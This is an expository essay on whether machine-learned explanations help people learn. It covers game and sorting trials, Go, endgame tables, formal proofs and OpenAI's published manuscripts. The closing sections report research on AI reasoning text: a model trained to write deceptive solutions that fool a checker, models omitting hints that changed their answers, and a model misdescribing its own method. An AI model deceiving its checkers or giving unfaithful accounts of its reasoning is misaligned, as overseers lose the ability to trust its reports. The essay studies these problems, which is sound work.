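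The researchers first tried noughts and crosses, with undergraduates, German school pupils and workers recruited online, and found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the explanations overwhelmed the pupils. The researchers therefore invented the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Nine territories lie on three islands, and each territory has one or more resources, such as water or fish. A player wins by taking all three territories on an island or three that share a resource. The three islands and five resources correspond to the eight winning lines in noughts and crosses, so the best strategy is the same, but few people recognise the game.

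A learning program called MIPlain worked out how the first player can win. Besides the rules of the game, the researchers gave it one concept, the pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. For a win in two moves, MIPlain learned to look for a move that leaves the player with exactly two pairs and the opponent with none. The opponent then can't win at once and can block only one of the pairs.

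Counting pairs saves a lot of searching. Suppose a player in ordinary noughts and crosses holds two opposite corners, her opponent holds the centre and a third corner, and it is her turn. If she can only make moves and recognise a finished line, she may have to try five moves, four replies to each and three answers to each reply, or 60 sequences in all. If she counts pairs, she has to look at only five positions to see that taking the last corner gives her two pairs and her opponent none.

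### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues proposed that the size of a strategy and the work needed to apply it both limit what a lesson can achieve. They call these two limits the cognitive window, a measurable version of Michie's human window.

They assume that people learn by searching through possible sets of rules. Suppose each rule follows one of m templates, such as "P is true if Q and R are true". A template has at most j conditions, and p concepts are available to fill its places. There are then m × p¹⁺ʲ possible rules, because the conclusion also needs a concept. If n is the largest number of rules that everyone in a group can grasp, the group can search at most this many sets of rules:

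B = (m × p¹⁺ʲ)ⁿ

If S is the number of possible sets of the kind that the taught strategy belongs to, the lesson does harm when S is too large:

E < 0 if S > B

For the Island Game, m is four and both p and j are two. A group that can grasp two rules can search 1,024 sets of rules, and a group that can grasp four can search about a million. The strategy for winning in three moves has seven rules when written out in full, which gives about 34 billion sets.

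The limit on work compares the taught strategy with a basic one that uses as few concepts as possible. Ai and colleagues add up the symbols in everything a person has to consider while answering a question. A board counts as ten symbols, one for the board itself and one for each square. Making a single move costs 34: 12 for the question, 21 for a statement containing the old and new boards, and one for the answer "true". If Cog is the total for a question q, then:

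E ≤ 0 if Cog(taught strategy, q) ≥ Cog(basic strategy, q)

So a lesson can help only if it saves work. The measure is crude, because a player may see the whole board at once. It also treats the "number of pairs" as already known, though a beginner has to check eight lines to find it.

### What happened in the Island Game

The main trial involved 58 people recruited online whose first scores were neither very high nor very low. They learned what a pair was and chose moves in 15 positions, five for each length of win. They then trained on nine positions, choosing between two moves in each and seeing which was right. Twenty-nine of them also got MIPlain's explanations, which gave the number of pairs after each move and marked what was missing from the wrong choice. Everyone then chose moves in rotated and reflected versions of the first 15 positions.

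| Moves needed to win | Taught strategy | Does it save work? | Is it short enough? | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Complete a line | No | Yes | None observed |
| Two | Make two pairs and leave the opponent none | Yes | Yes | Beneficial (p = 0.028) |
| Three | Make one pair, such that after the reply you have no pair but can win in two | Yes | No | Harmful (p = 0.005) |

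The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. The researchers tested wins of three lengths, which gave them three chances to find an effect. A common correction for this would require p to be below about 0.017. The harmful effect meets that threshold, but the beneficial one doesn't, so the trial gives better evidence that explanations can hurt than that they can help.

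Ai and colleagues think people remembered only part of the longest strategy. A position from noughts and crosses shows how this could do harm. The first player has a corner and the opponent has the edge square beside it. If the first player takes the centre, she makes a pair, her opponent has to block it, and she can then make two pairs at once. Taking the opposite corner also makes a pair, but her opponent blocks it by taking the centre, which gives him a pair, and the game is a draw with correct play. A pupil who remembers only "make a pair" can't tell which move is better, while someone who learned alone may still look at what happens next.

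The result fits the cognitive window but isn't an independent test of it, because Ai and colleagues estimated how many rules people could grasp by using written answers that players gave after the same training. The online players' answers suggested a limit of two rules, and the Bamberg students' answers suggested four. Any limit from two to six would have put the seven-rule strategy outside the window. The data therefore support the simpler claim that a long strategy is harder to learn than a short one. They can't show that people search through 1,024 possibilities, or any other number, and people who read an explanation may not be searching at all.

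The students' results can't settle the question either, because the groups were too small. The researchers removed students with very high or very low first scores, and others dropped out, leaving only two in the group without explanations and seven in the group with them.

### Teaching the parts first

If a long strategy overloads people, a teacher could split it into parts and teach the simplest first. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tried this with sorting in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*. People had to arrange pictures of fruit by weight, using only a balance that compared two at a time. They also learned to merge two rows already in order. Merging is the main step in merge sort, a fast method that joins short ordered rows into longer ones until only one is left.

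The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to the average. About half learned to merge before they learned to sort, and the rest learned to sort first. In each group, about 20 people also saw explanations of merging based on machine-learned rules.

People who learned merging first were better at sorting (p = 0.001). A plausible explanation is that someone who already has the concept "merge" can describe the whole method in one short sentence, while someone without it has to discover the merging step and the plan for using it at the same time.

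But everyone took the sorting test last. Those who learned to sort first therefore had a lesson and a test on merging between their sorting practice and the sorting test, while the others had practised sorting right before it. Forgetting may explain some of the difference.

The explanations had no significant effect on scores for merging or sorting. The cognitive window predicted this for merging, because the machine's rules took no less work than the basic method. The result is weak support for that prediction, though, because a modest benefit could easily go undetected in groups of about 20.

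Ai and colleagues also compared each person's sequence of weighings with those of 24 sorting programs. Among the people who learned merging first without explanations, 2 of 80 practice attempts and 16 of 160 final-test attempts resembled merge sort. Those who also saw the explanations moved more towards quick sort, from 14 of 80 attempts to 38 of 160. Quick sort splits the items into lighter and heavier groups and then sorts each group. Nobody had taught them quick sort, so the lessons seem to have given some people a general idea of dividing up the problem. Still, most attempts in both groups resembled other methods or none of the 24 programs.

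### Lessons written by language models

People wrote the templates for the explanations in these trials, and every new subject needs new templates. In 2025 Ai and colleagues tried to automate this. A program learned rules for finding a fault in an electrical circuit, language models put the rules into plain English, and other language models graded the explanations. Human experts then chose from the highest-rated ones.

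Pupils had to choose the first test to perform on a circuit with one faulty part. The best test splits the possible faults most evenly. With eight possible faults, a test that divides them four and four gives one bit of information, and a test that separates one from the other seven gives about 0.54 bits. ID3 uses the same measure to choose its questions.

Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from examples alone, 62 also had the language models' explanations and 42 had short explanations written by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), or on two other tasks that can be solved with the same strategy, blocked water pipes (p = 0.85) and searching an ordered list (p = 0.41).

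The researchers also analyzed separately the 56 people who had done best on their first attempt. In this group, people given the experts' explanations did better on circuits than those who learned alone, by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect. They also did better than people given the language models' explanations. But the analysis was exploratory, with fewer than 20 people per condition on average, and the researchers tried several other ways of dividing the participants. The result justifies another trial but isn't evidence that short explanations work.

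The more secure finding is that a high grade from a language model did not mean an explanation helped people. The models had rated the automated explanations above the hand-written templates from earlier trials, which they marked down as too thin, but the automated explanations did not measurably help anyone. Some of the highly rated ones ignored the structure of the circuit, a serious mistake that the human experts caught. The experts' explanations were brief and focused on the decision. The language models' versions were better organised but longer, and the graders did not penalise the length.

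### Flowcharts and tips

People who have to use a strategy at work may not need to memorise it. In *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2020) turned machine-learned strategies into flowcharts that people can follow while making a decision.

Their strategies are for planning, which in this work means deciding what to find out next and when to stop. Someone choosing an investment, for example, could look up the returns first, drop the options with low returns, and check the charges only for those that remain. The best strategy has the highest value of:

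RR = expected value of the decision − expected cost of reaching it

A computer can find a strategy close to this by trial and error, but usually in a form that people can't read. The researchers' program, AI-Interpret, records many examples of the strategy and sorts them into groups. It then looks for a simple rule that performs well and describes as many of the groups as possible. The rule combines yes-or-no conditions with "and" and "or", so it can be drawn as a flowchart. The program can leave out examples that would make the rule complicated, much as a pupil could drop the rare exceptions from Shapiro's tree.

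In three large experiments, each on a different kind of planning problem, the flowcharts significantly improved people's decisions. In a fourth, flowcharts helped more than training in which people got feedback on their performance and learned the right decision after each mistake.

These gains are more consistent than those in the trials of ultra-strong learning, but the tasks and what they require of people are different. E measures how well people perform after the explanation is taken away. People using a flowchart still have it in front of them, much like the child in the counter game, who can play perfectly for as long as she holds the card.

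Flowcharts can also be tedious to follow. In 2022 Becker, Skirzyński, van Opheusden and Lieder rewrote such rules as step-by-step instructions in ordinary language. People understood these more easily than the earlier decision aids, and used them to make better decisions when planning a road trip or choosing a mortgage.

Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Park Sinchaisri went further in 2021 and taught only a single tip. Their players ran a virtual kitchen, assigning tasks to workers to finish orders quickly. A program compared earlier players' moves with those of a near-optimal strategy and looked for the short tip that would bring players' results closest to the strategy's. Its tips improved results significantly more than tips from simpler methods. A single tip is well within any plausible limit on size, and because the program chose it for its effect on results, it avoided rules that were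 true but made little difference.

### Go after AlphaGo

Go is a board game with far more possible positions than chess. Professional players had strong reason to learn from a machine after March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

In 2023 Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim, van Opheusden and Tom Griffiths published a study of more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to compare the chances of winning after each player's move with the chances after the program's preferred move. Human moves became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and the quality of these new moves improved.

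Go players got two kinds of help at different times, so the effects can be compared. After AlphaGo's matches, players could study its moves but couldn't use the program to analyze positions. In late 2017 volunteers released Leela Zero, a strong program that anyone could run. Players could now enter any position and see the estimated chance of winning after each move, along with the line of play the program predicted would follow. An earlier paper by Shin, Kim and Minkyung Kim, from 2021, found clear improvement only after players could inspect the program's analysis.

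This fits Michie's complaint that a stream of good moves comes without an explanation. But the study could not assign players to groups at random. AlphaGo's ideas may have taken a year or two to spread, and Leela Zero also let players practise far more and check their own mistakes.

Leela Zero's analysis gives much the same information as Roycroft got from Thompson's table: good moves, a value for each position and lines of play, but no concepts or goals. It seems to have helped the Go players a great deal, while Roycroft achieved only partial mastery. The Go players were full-time professionals with teachers, training partners and centuries of theory, and they could use the program to correct ideas they already had. Roycroft worked largely alone on an ending with almost no theory. He was also trying to win every position against perfect defence, whereas the Go players only needed to play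 better than before.

Memorising could account for part of the improvement in Go. In 2023 Sukwoong Choi and three colleagues analysed 749,190 moves by professionals and found the largest gains early in the game. They pointed out that uncertainty is greatest there, but early moves are also the easiest to memorise, as chess masters do with openings. Even when a player makes a move that no person had played before, they may have first seen it in a program.

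### Understanding or obedience?

Most of these studies measure whether people can carry out a strategy. In the Island Game, the final positions were rotations or reflections of the first ones. A pupil could get them right by counting pairs as instructed, without knowing why two pairs win.

Ai and colleagues asked some players to explain their moves. Online players who had learned alone chose the right move for a one-move win in 8 of 9 cases when they explained it well, and in 8 of 19 when they explained it poorly. Nobody explained the moves for three-move wins well, but students who had seen MIPlain's explanations still chose the right move in 14 of 19 cases. People could apparently do more than they could explain, as Michie found with experts.

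The standard for a good explanation also favoured people who repeated the lesson. An answer counted as good if it mentioned all of MIPlain's concepts in the order the program used them, or correctly said how at least one of them led to the win. Someone who understood the position in other terms would score badly. The evidence that the lesson improved explanations is weak too. For two-move wins, 2 of the 37 answers from online players who had the lesson were good, compared with 1 of 33 from those who had not. The difference was larger among the students, at 9 of 23 compared with 1 of 9, but these answers came from only 13 people.

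The kitchen game gives better evidence that people do more than follow instructions. Players who got a tip combined it with their own experience and found other parts of a good strategy that the tip didn't mention, much as a child told to leave 4 counters might work out for herself that she should also leave 8. This doesn't show that the players could explain the whole strategy.

People may also obey a machine too readily, because a clear explanation can be persuasive even when it is wrong. Ai and colleagues cite research by Stumpf and colleagues on people who rely too heavily on explanations from inaccurate systems. Someone who can carry out a strategy but doesn't know why it works is unlikely to notice the mistake.

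Researchers could test for this by putting a mistake in the lesson. If the card for the counter game wrongly lists "take one" as the move from 14, a child who relies on it will leave 13, while someone who knows why multiples of four matter will take two. The highly rated explanations from the 2025 trial that ignored the structure of the circuit would suit such a test, but the experts removed them before the lessons began because they did not want to teach people a wrong strategy.

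## What can be checked when a chain is too long to follow?

A child can avoid a wrong move from 14 without knowing about multiples of four, as long as someone checks her card before she gets it. A short program that works backwards from the empty table could test all 21 entries. She could then rely on the card completely without knowing why it works. Chess players need this kind of check more, because nobody can follow every line of a long ending, and even experts have written sensible-looking advice that turned out to be wrong.

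### Proving that a plan always mates

In 1978 Bratko proved by hand that a player who follows his five goals for mating with king and rook always mates. Niblett then had a computer prove it in two different ways. The goals look right, but that is weak evidence, because Bratko's advice for rook against knight looked right too.

The hand proof rests on five lemmas, which are small results that together give the main one. Slightly simplified and put in the order of play, they are:

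1. From any position, White can get the rook safely between the two kings within five plies.
2. No black move can undo this.
3. If the white king is more than two steps from the critical square, where it can help the rook, it can move closer.
4. Once it is within two steps, White can reduce the black king's room in at most three moves.
5. Once the room is down to two squares, White always mates.

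White can't keep reducing the room forever, so the game has to end in mate. Proving the lemmas by hand means going through many separate cases. Niblett's program proved them by marking positions instead. For the first lemma, it marked every position in which the rook stood between the kings and Black was to move, and worked back five plies as if building a table. Then it checked that it had marked every legal position with White to move.

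The second proof has no lemmas. The program starts from the checkmates and works backwards, almost as it would for an endgame table. But Bratko's goals often allow White several moves, and the proof has to cover all of them. The distance to mate therefore depends on her slowest allowed move, where a table would use her fastest:

White to move: d(p) = 1 + the largest d(q) that the advice allows

The rule for Black's moves stays the same.

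Every position received a number, so Black could not lead White round in circles. The program took less than 15 minutes and showed that mate takes at most 63 plies once the rook is between the kings. Adding five plies to get the rook there and one for Black's reply gives a limit of 69 plies, or 35 moves by White. Bratko's hand proof had given a limit of 77.

The second proof is simpler and more exact, but Niblett called it "less transparent to the human reader". A reader learns from the five lemmas what White has to preserve and what she has to reduce, but learns from the result of the second proof only that no position was left over. The lemmas don't require anyone to follow every position either, since a machine can check the cases within each one and a person can follow just the five steps.

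A proof of this kind covers the strategy but not the programs that carried it out, which Niblett assumed were correct. Still, writing one requires stating things that players leave unsaid. In king and pawn against king, White wins whenever the pawn can reach the last row without help, but in one exceptional position every promotion that could otherwise win gives stalemate. The standard textbook also describes some positions as won without adding that Black must not be able to take the pawn at once, a condition that any player would understand but that a proof has to include.

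### One table against another

Niblett could check Bratko's first advice for the rook-against-knight ending because he had a table for it. The table also has to be checked, and Michie and Hayes-Michie did this by building a second one.

A simpler test is to have a program check, for every position, that the table's entry is consistent with the entries one ply away. This would catch a damaged file or a counting error. But the test needs a list of legal moves, and if that list comes from the code that built the table, the test will repeat any mistake in the list.

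Some mistakes would also leave the table consistent. Niblett considered leaving out every position that could not have arisen from an earlier one in the same ending, on the grounds that such positions are illegal. But some are legal, such as a rook-against-knight position in which a white pawn has just captured a piece and promoted to the rook now giving check. No other entry depends on these positions, so the table would still be consistent without them.

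A second programmer who starts from the rules of chess is unlikely to make the same mistake, so comparing the two programmers' tables can reveal errors. The comparison loses its value if they share code or misread a rule in the same way. Two tables with the same totals of wins, draws and losses, as de Man's and Bourzutschky's had, could also still disagree about particular positions, though that would be an odd coincidence.

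Michie and Hayes-Michie set out to build their own table for queen against two bishops and compare it with Thompson's. Just moving their existing programs from one computer to another revealed discrepancies that took five months to sort out.

If two independent tables agree, it is reasonable to believe both. But this is the confidence a scientist gets from repeating a measurement, and nobody has followed an argument from the rules of chess to each entry. Philosophers of mathematics have debated whether that kind of confidence is enough for a proof.

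### A proof that nobody can survey

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which is that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must have different colours. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 1,500 arrangements of countries. They also showed that a map with any of these arrangements can be reduced to a smaller one, and that if four colours are enough for the smaller map, they are enough for the original. So there can't be a smallest map that needs five. A computer spent more than a thousand hours on the second part, and nobody has checked all of it by hand.

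In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour proof was a new kind of proof. In his view, an ordinary proof is convincing, can be written in a formal language, and is surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and check every step. The four-colour proof is not surveyable. Mathematicians believe the computer's part because they know from experience that computers have been reliable. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem has to change what they mean by "proof" and allow a kind of experiment in mathematics.

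He imagined Martian mathematicians with a genius called Simon, whose results were so good that the others began to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He argued that an appeal to a computer has the same form, so the only reason to accept the computer and dismiss Simon is that we have better evidence that the computer is reliable.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people recognise one. In his view, a proof that is too long to survey is still a proof, and a computer helps us check it, as pencil and paper did. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in the same year that mathematicians had always relied on evidence from experience, because anyone who accepts the result of a long calculation trusts that the person who did it was careful and remembered the intermediate results correctly.

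The second reply is hard to answer. Small slips add up over many steps, so going through a long proof oneself does not give certainty. The history of the theorem also supports the reply. In the early 1980s a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found a significant error in the part of the proof that people had worked through by hand. Appel and Haken later corrected it.

So the two kinds of proof seem to differ only in degree, at least in reliability. The replies don't help someone who wants to know why four colours are enough, because the proof contains nearly 1,500 cases that all happen to work and no idea as simple as "leave a multiple of four".

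### What a Lean check certifies

In 2005 Georges Gonthier produced a version of the four-colour proof in which a computer program, the proof assistant Coq, checked every step, including the parts that people had done by hand. Lean is a newer proof assistant.

In Lean, an author writes the definitions, the statement to be proved and the proof in a formal language. Lean's kernel, a small part of the program, then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If the kernel accepts a proof with no gaps or extra assumptions, people need to trust the kernel and the computer but not the author, even if nobody can read the proof. This is better than having two tables, because a single proof is enough.

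However, Lean checks the statement that the author wrote, and people have to decide whether it is the one the author meant. For example, suppose players in a variant of the counter game may take one, three or four counters. Lean's natural numbers stop at zero, so it calculates 2 − 3 as 0. If an author writes that a pile of n becomes n − 1, n − 3 or n − 4, but forgets to require that the pile has enough counters, a player facing a pile of two can "take three" and win.

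This changes who wins from other piles too. In the real game, a player with five counters takes three and leaves two. The opponent can take only one, and the player takes the last. In the misdescribed game, a player facing five counters is lost, because every move leaves a number from which the opponent can win immediately, and Lean would accept a valid proof of this.

The author has made the same kind of omission as the chess textbook that doesn't mention taking the pawn. A statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so checking the statement takes much less work than checking the proof. But a statement in research mathematics may depend on a long series of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change its meaning.

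Lean also doesn't identify which step contains the central idea of a proof. Its kernel checks that step the same way it checks routine algebra. Readers who want to know why a result holds, or whether the same idea would solve another problem, have to work that out themselves.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. They belong to 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, and that such a proof helps to establish that a result is logically sound, but not that it is new or important.

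*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors less than 24 hours after their release. *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* (Mint) explains that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. A proof assistant's kernel would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign, but it can't find a missing citation or tell whether a hypothesis is the one the author intended.

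The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total, but this figure only includes problems found almost immediately. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he worries mainly about the proofs without Lean versions, which make up more than half. An independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and experts usually take months or years to review a major result.

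Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says OpenAI gave statistics on how many problems it attempted. To judge a proof that has no Lean version, a reader would also need to know how often the model writes a convincing proof of something false.

Some mathematicians have found the manuscripts very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University was similarly rude about some of the texts. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of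 Chile noticed that the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. These reactions concern only a handful of papers, so they are weak evidence about the rest.

A Lean proof could settle whether the colleague's favourite problem has been solved, but it would not make the paper easier to understand. Mathematicians could then use the result in their own proofs, though they could not try the method on other problems. OpenAI seems to recognise this, since it describes the manuscripts as raw research data and plans to pay for workshops on understanding the major results.

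The time needed for formal checking may not be the main obstacle. Mint reports that OpenAI says its model spent 88 hours on a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluids, and that formalising and verifying the solution took another 17 hours. If that is typical, Lean proofs could become routine, and too few people would have time to work out what they mean.

Lee also asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results, which it called "a serious hallucination". That answer is a reason to look more closely at the result, but it can't replace a check, because ChatGPT also makes mistakes and the reader would have to verify its reasoning too.

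### Training models to be easy to check

Most questions that people ask language models have no formal statement for Lean to check. People may instead read the model's reasoning text, the steps it writes before its answer, to judge whether the answer is right or to learn how the model arrived at it.

In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI worked on the first of these uses by training a small model to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. They trained a larger model to write correct solutions that the small model would accept and, in a second role, wrong solutions that would fool it. As training went on, people with little time became better at checking the honest solutions but worse at checking the deceptive ones. When the researchers instead rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to check.

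Later work has relied more on machines to read the proofs. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write mathematical proofs and look for faults in them before another model graded them. This can make the proofs more rigorous, but the reactions to OpenAI's manuscripts suggest that a proof that passes a machine's check may still be hard for a person to follow.

### Which step depends on which?

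In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell how a model uses its own reasoning text. They had the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 solve 15 easy arithmetic problems. Then they removed one earlier sentence at a time from the reasoning and had the model write the next sentence again. If the next sentence changed in meaning, they counted it as dependent on the removed sentence.

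Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions based on these texts. Each question showed a target sentence and four earlier ones, only one of which affected the target when removed. Participants also saw how the target would begin without that sentence. They picked the right sentence 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. The best participant got 48 per cent right and the worst 12 per cent. People who took longer or had a scientific background did no better.

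People often agreed with one another, but agreement was a poor guide. On half of the questions, at least 50 per cent chose the same sentence, and this favourite was right in only 40 per cent of cases. (The abstract gives 42.)

One question was about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters," depended on an earlier sentence, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model would have begun to work out what to find first. The target also seems to depend on a sentence that repeats the facts of the problem, but when the researchers removed that one, the model still wrote much the same thing, presumably because the distance was also in the original question.

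This example also shows a limit of the test. A reader who picks the sentence with the facts has correctly identified what the target sentence follows from, but Levy and colleagues asked which deletion would change what the model wrote next. Their method also misses some kinds of dependence. If two earlier sentences contain the same fact, the model can use either, so deleting only one changes nothing, and the method counts neither as a sentence the target depends on.

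The results are therefore good evidence that people can't predict from the text how these models will continue, but they don't show that people can't check the arithmetic. People did much better on DeepSeek-R1's texts, at 38 per cent, than on Qwen-3's, at 21 per cent. The Qwen-3 figure is below chance, which suggests that readers had a consistent but wrong idea of how the reasoning worked. With only 50 questions, though, the choice of questions could have had a large effect.

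### A readable chain may not be the computation

In other work from 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found further evidence that reasoning text can be clear and still leave out what produced the answer. They gave models questions with hints about the answer. When a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning text only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign of the hint.

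A model's account of what it has just done can also be wrong. Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of connections in the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. Anyone can check that this method is correct, but the model had used a different one.

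Kaya Stechly and colleagues trained small models to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a search. Other models, trained on steps that belonged to different mazes, did about as well and sometimes better. Producing text before an answer can apparently help a model even when the text makes no sense as reasoning about the problem.

Tomek Korbak and many colleagues argued in 2025 that a model can do only limited calculation before it writes the next word, so on a hard problem it has to use its reasoning text as a kind of working memory. They argued that the text must therefore contain part of the real calculation. They concluded that reading it can help people notice misbehaviour, though changes in training could make it less informative.

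This argument is compatible with most of the evidence against reasoning text, because that evidence comes largely from easy tasks. The models in Levy's test solved every problem and may hardly have needed the text. But readers can't use the argument to work out which sentences matter, and they could misunderstand how the parts fit together even if a text contained the whole calculation.

### Dividing a chain into parts

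A reader who can't follow 66 steps at once can divide them into six parts of 11. When she starts a new part, she only has to remember what the previous one established. This doesn't by itself make mistakes less likely, though. If she gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, she still has only a 26 per cent chance of getting all 66 right.

The gain comes when two people check the same chain. Suppose that their slips are independent, and that whenever their results differ they can find out who was right. If they compare only their final results, at least one of them has to get through all 66 steps without a slip, and the chance of that is:

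1 − (1 − 0.98⁶⁶)² ≈ 46 per cent

If they compare results after each part, one of them only has to get through each group of 11 steps:

(1 − (1 − 0.98¹¹)²)⁶ ≈ 78 per cent

As with two tables, this gain disappears if both people make the same mistake for the same reason.

Checking the parts can also miss an error in how they fit together. In Niblett's example of king and rook against king, White has a king on b6 and a rook on d6, and Black's king is on b8. The rook can mate at once on d8. But a program that only looks for a forced mate within three plies may play the rook to c6 instead, because Black then has to go to a8 and the rook mates on c8. If the program searches again after Black's move, it may find another three-ply mate and play the rook back to d6. The black king then returns to b8, which restores the original position. The program never gives mate, although every search finds a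 forced one. Bratko's advice avoids this by trying checks first.

Two correct results can also lead to a false conclusion. In noughts and crosses, suppose a player has two lines that each need one more mark, and it is her opponent's turn. Separate checks of the two lines would each show that she can't force that line, because her opponent can block it. But her opponent can't block both, so she wins. Niblett points out that this happens with chess plans too, where White may be able to force one of two goals without being able to force either one in particular.

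The error in OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts spread from one part to others. A reader who checked only one of the two related papers, and assumed the faulty result was correct, might have found nothing wrong.

One remedy is to write down exactly what each part assumes and guarantees. Robert Floyd proposed this for computer programs in 1967, and Bratko's proof works similarly. For instance, its lemma about reducing the room applies only when the rook is safely between the kings and the white king is close enough, and earlier lemmas guarantee both conditions. Lean likewise lets a proof use an earlier result only if the proof meets that result's stated conditions.

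Reasoning text has no such conditions written between its parts. Someone who divides it up has to decide what each part depends on from the earlier ones, and Levy's readers were not good at this. They might well have left out "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", since it contains nothing to check.
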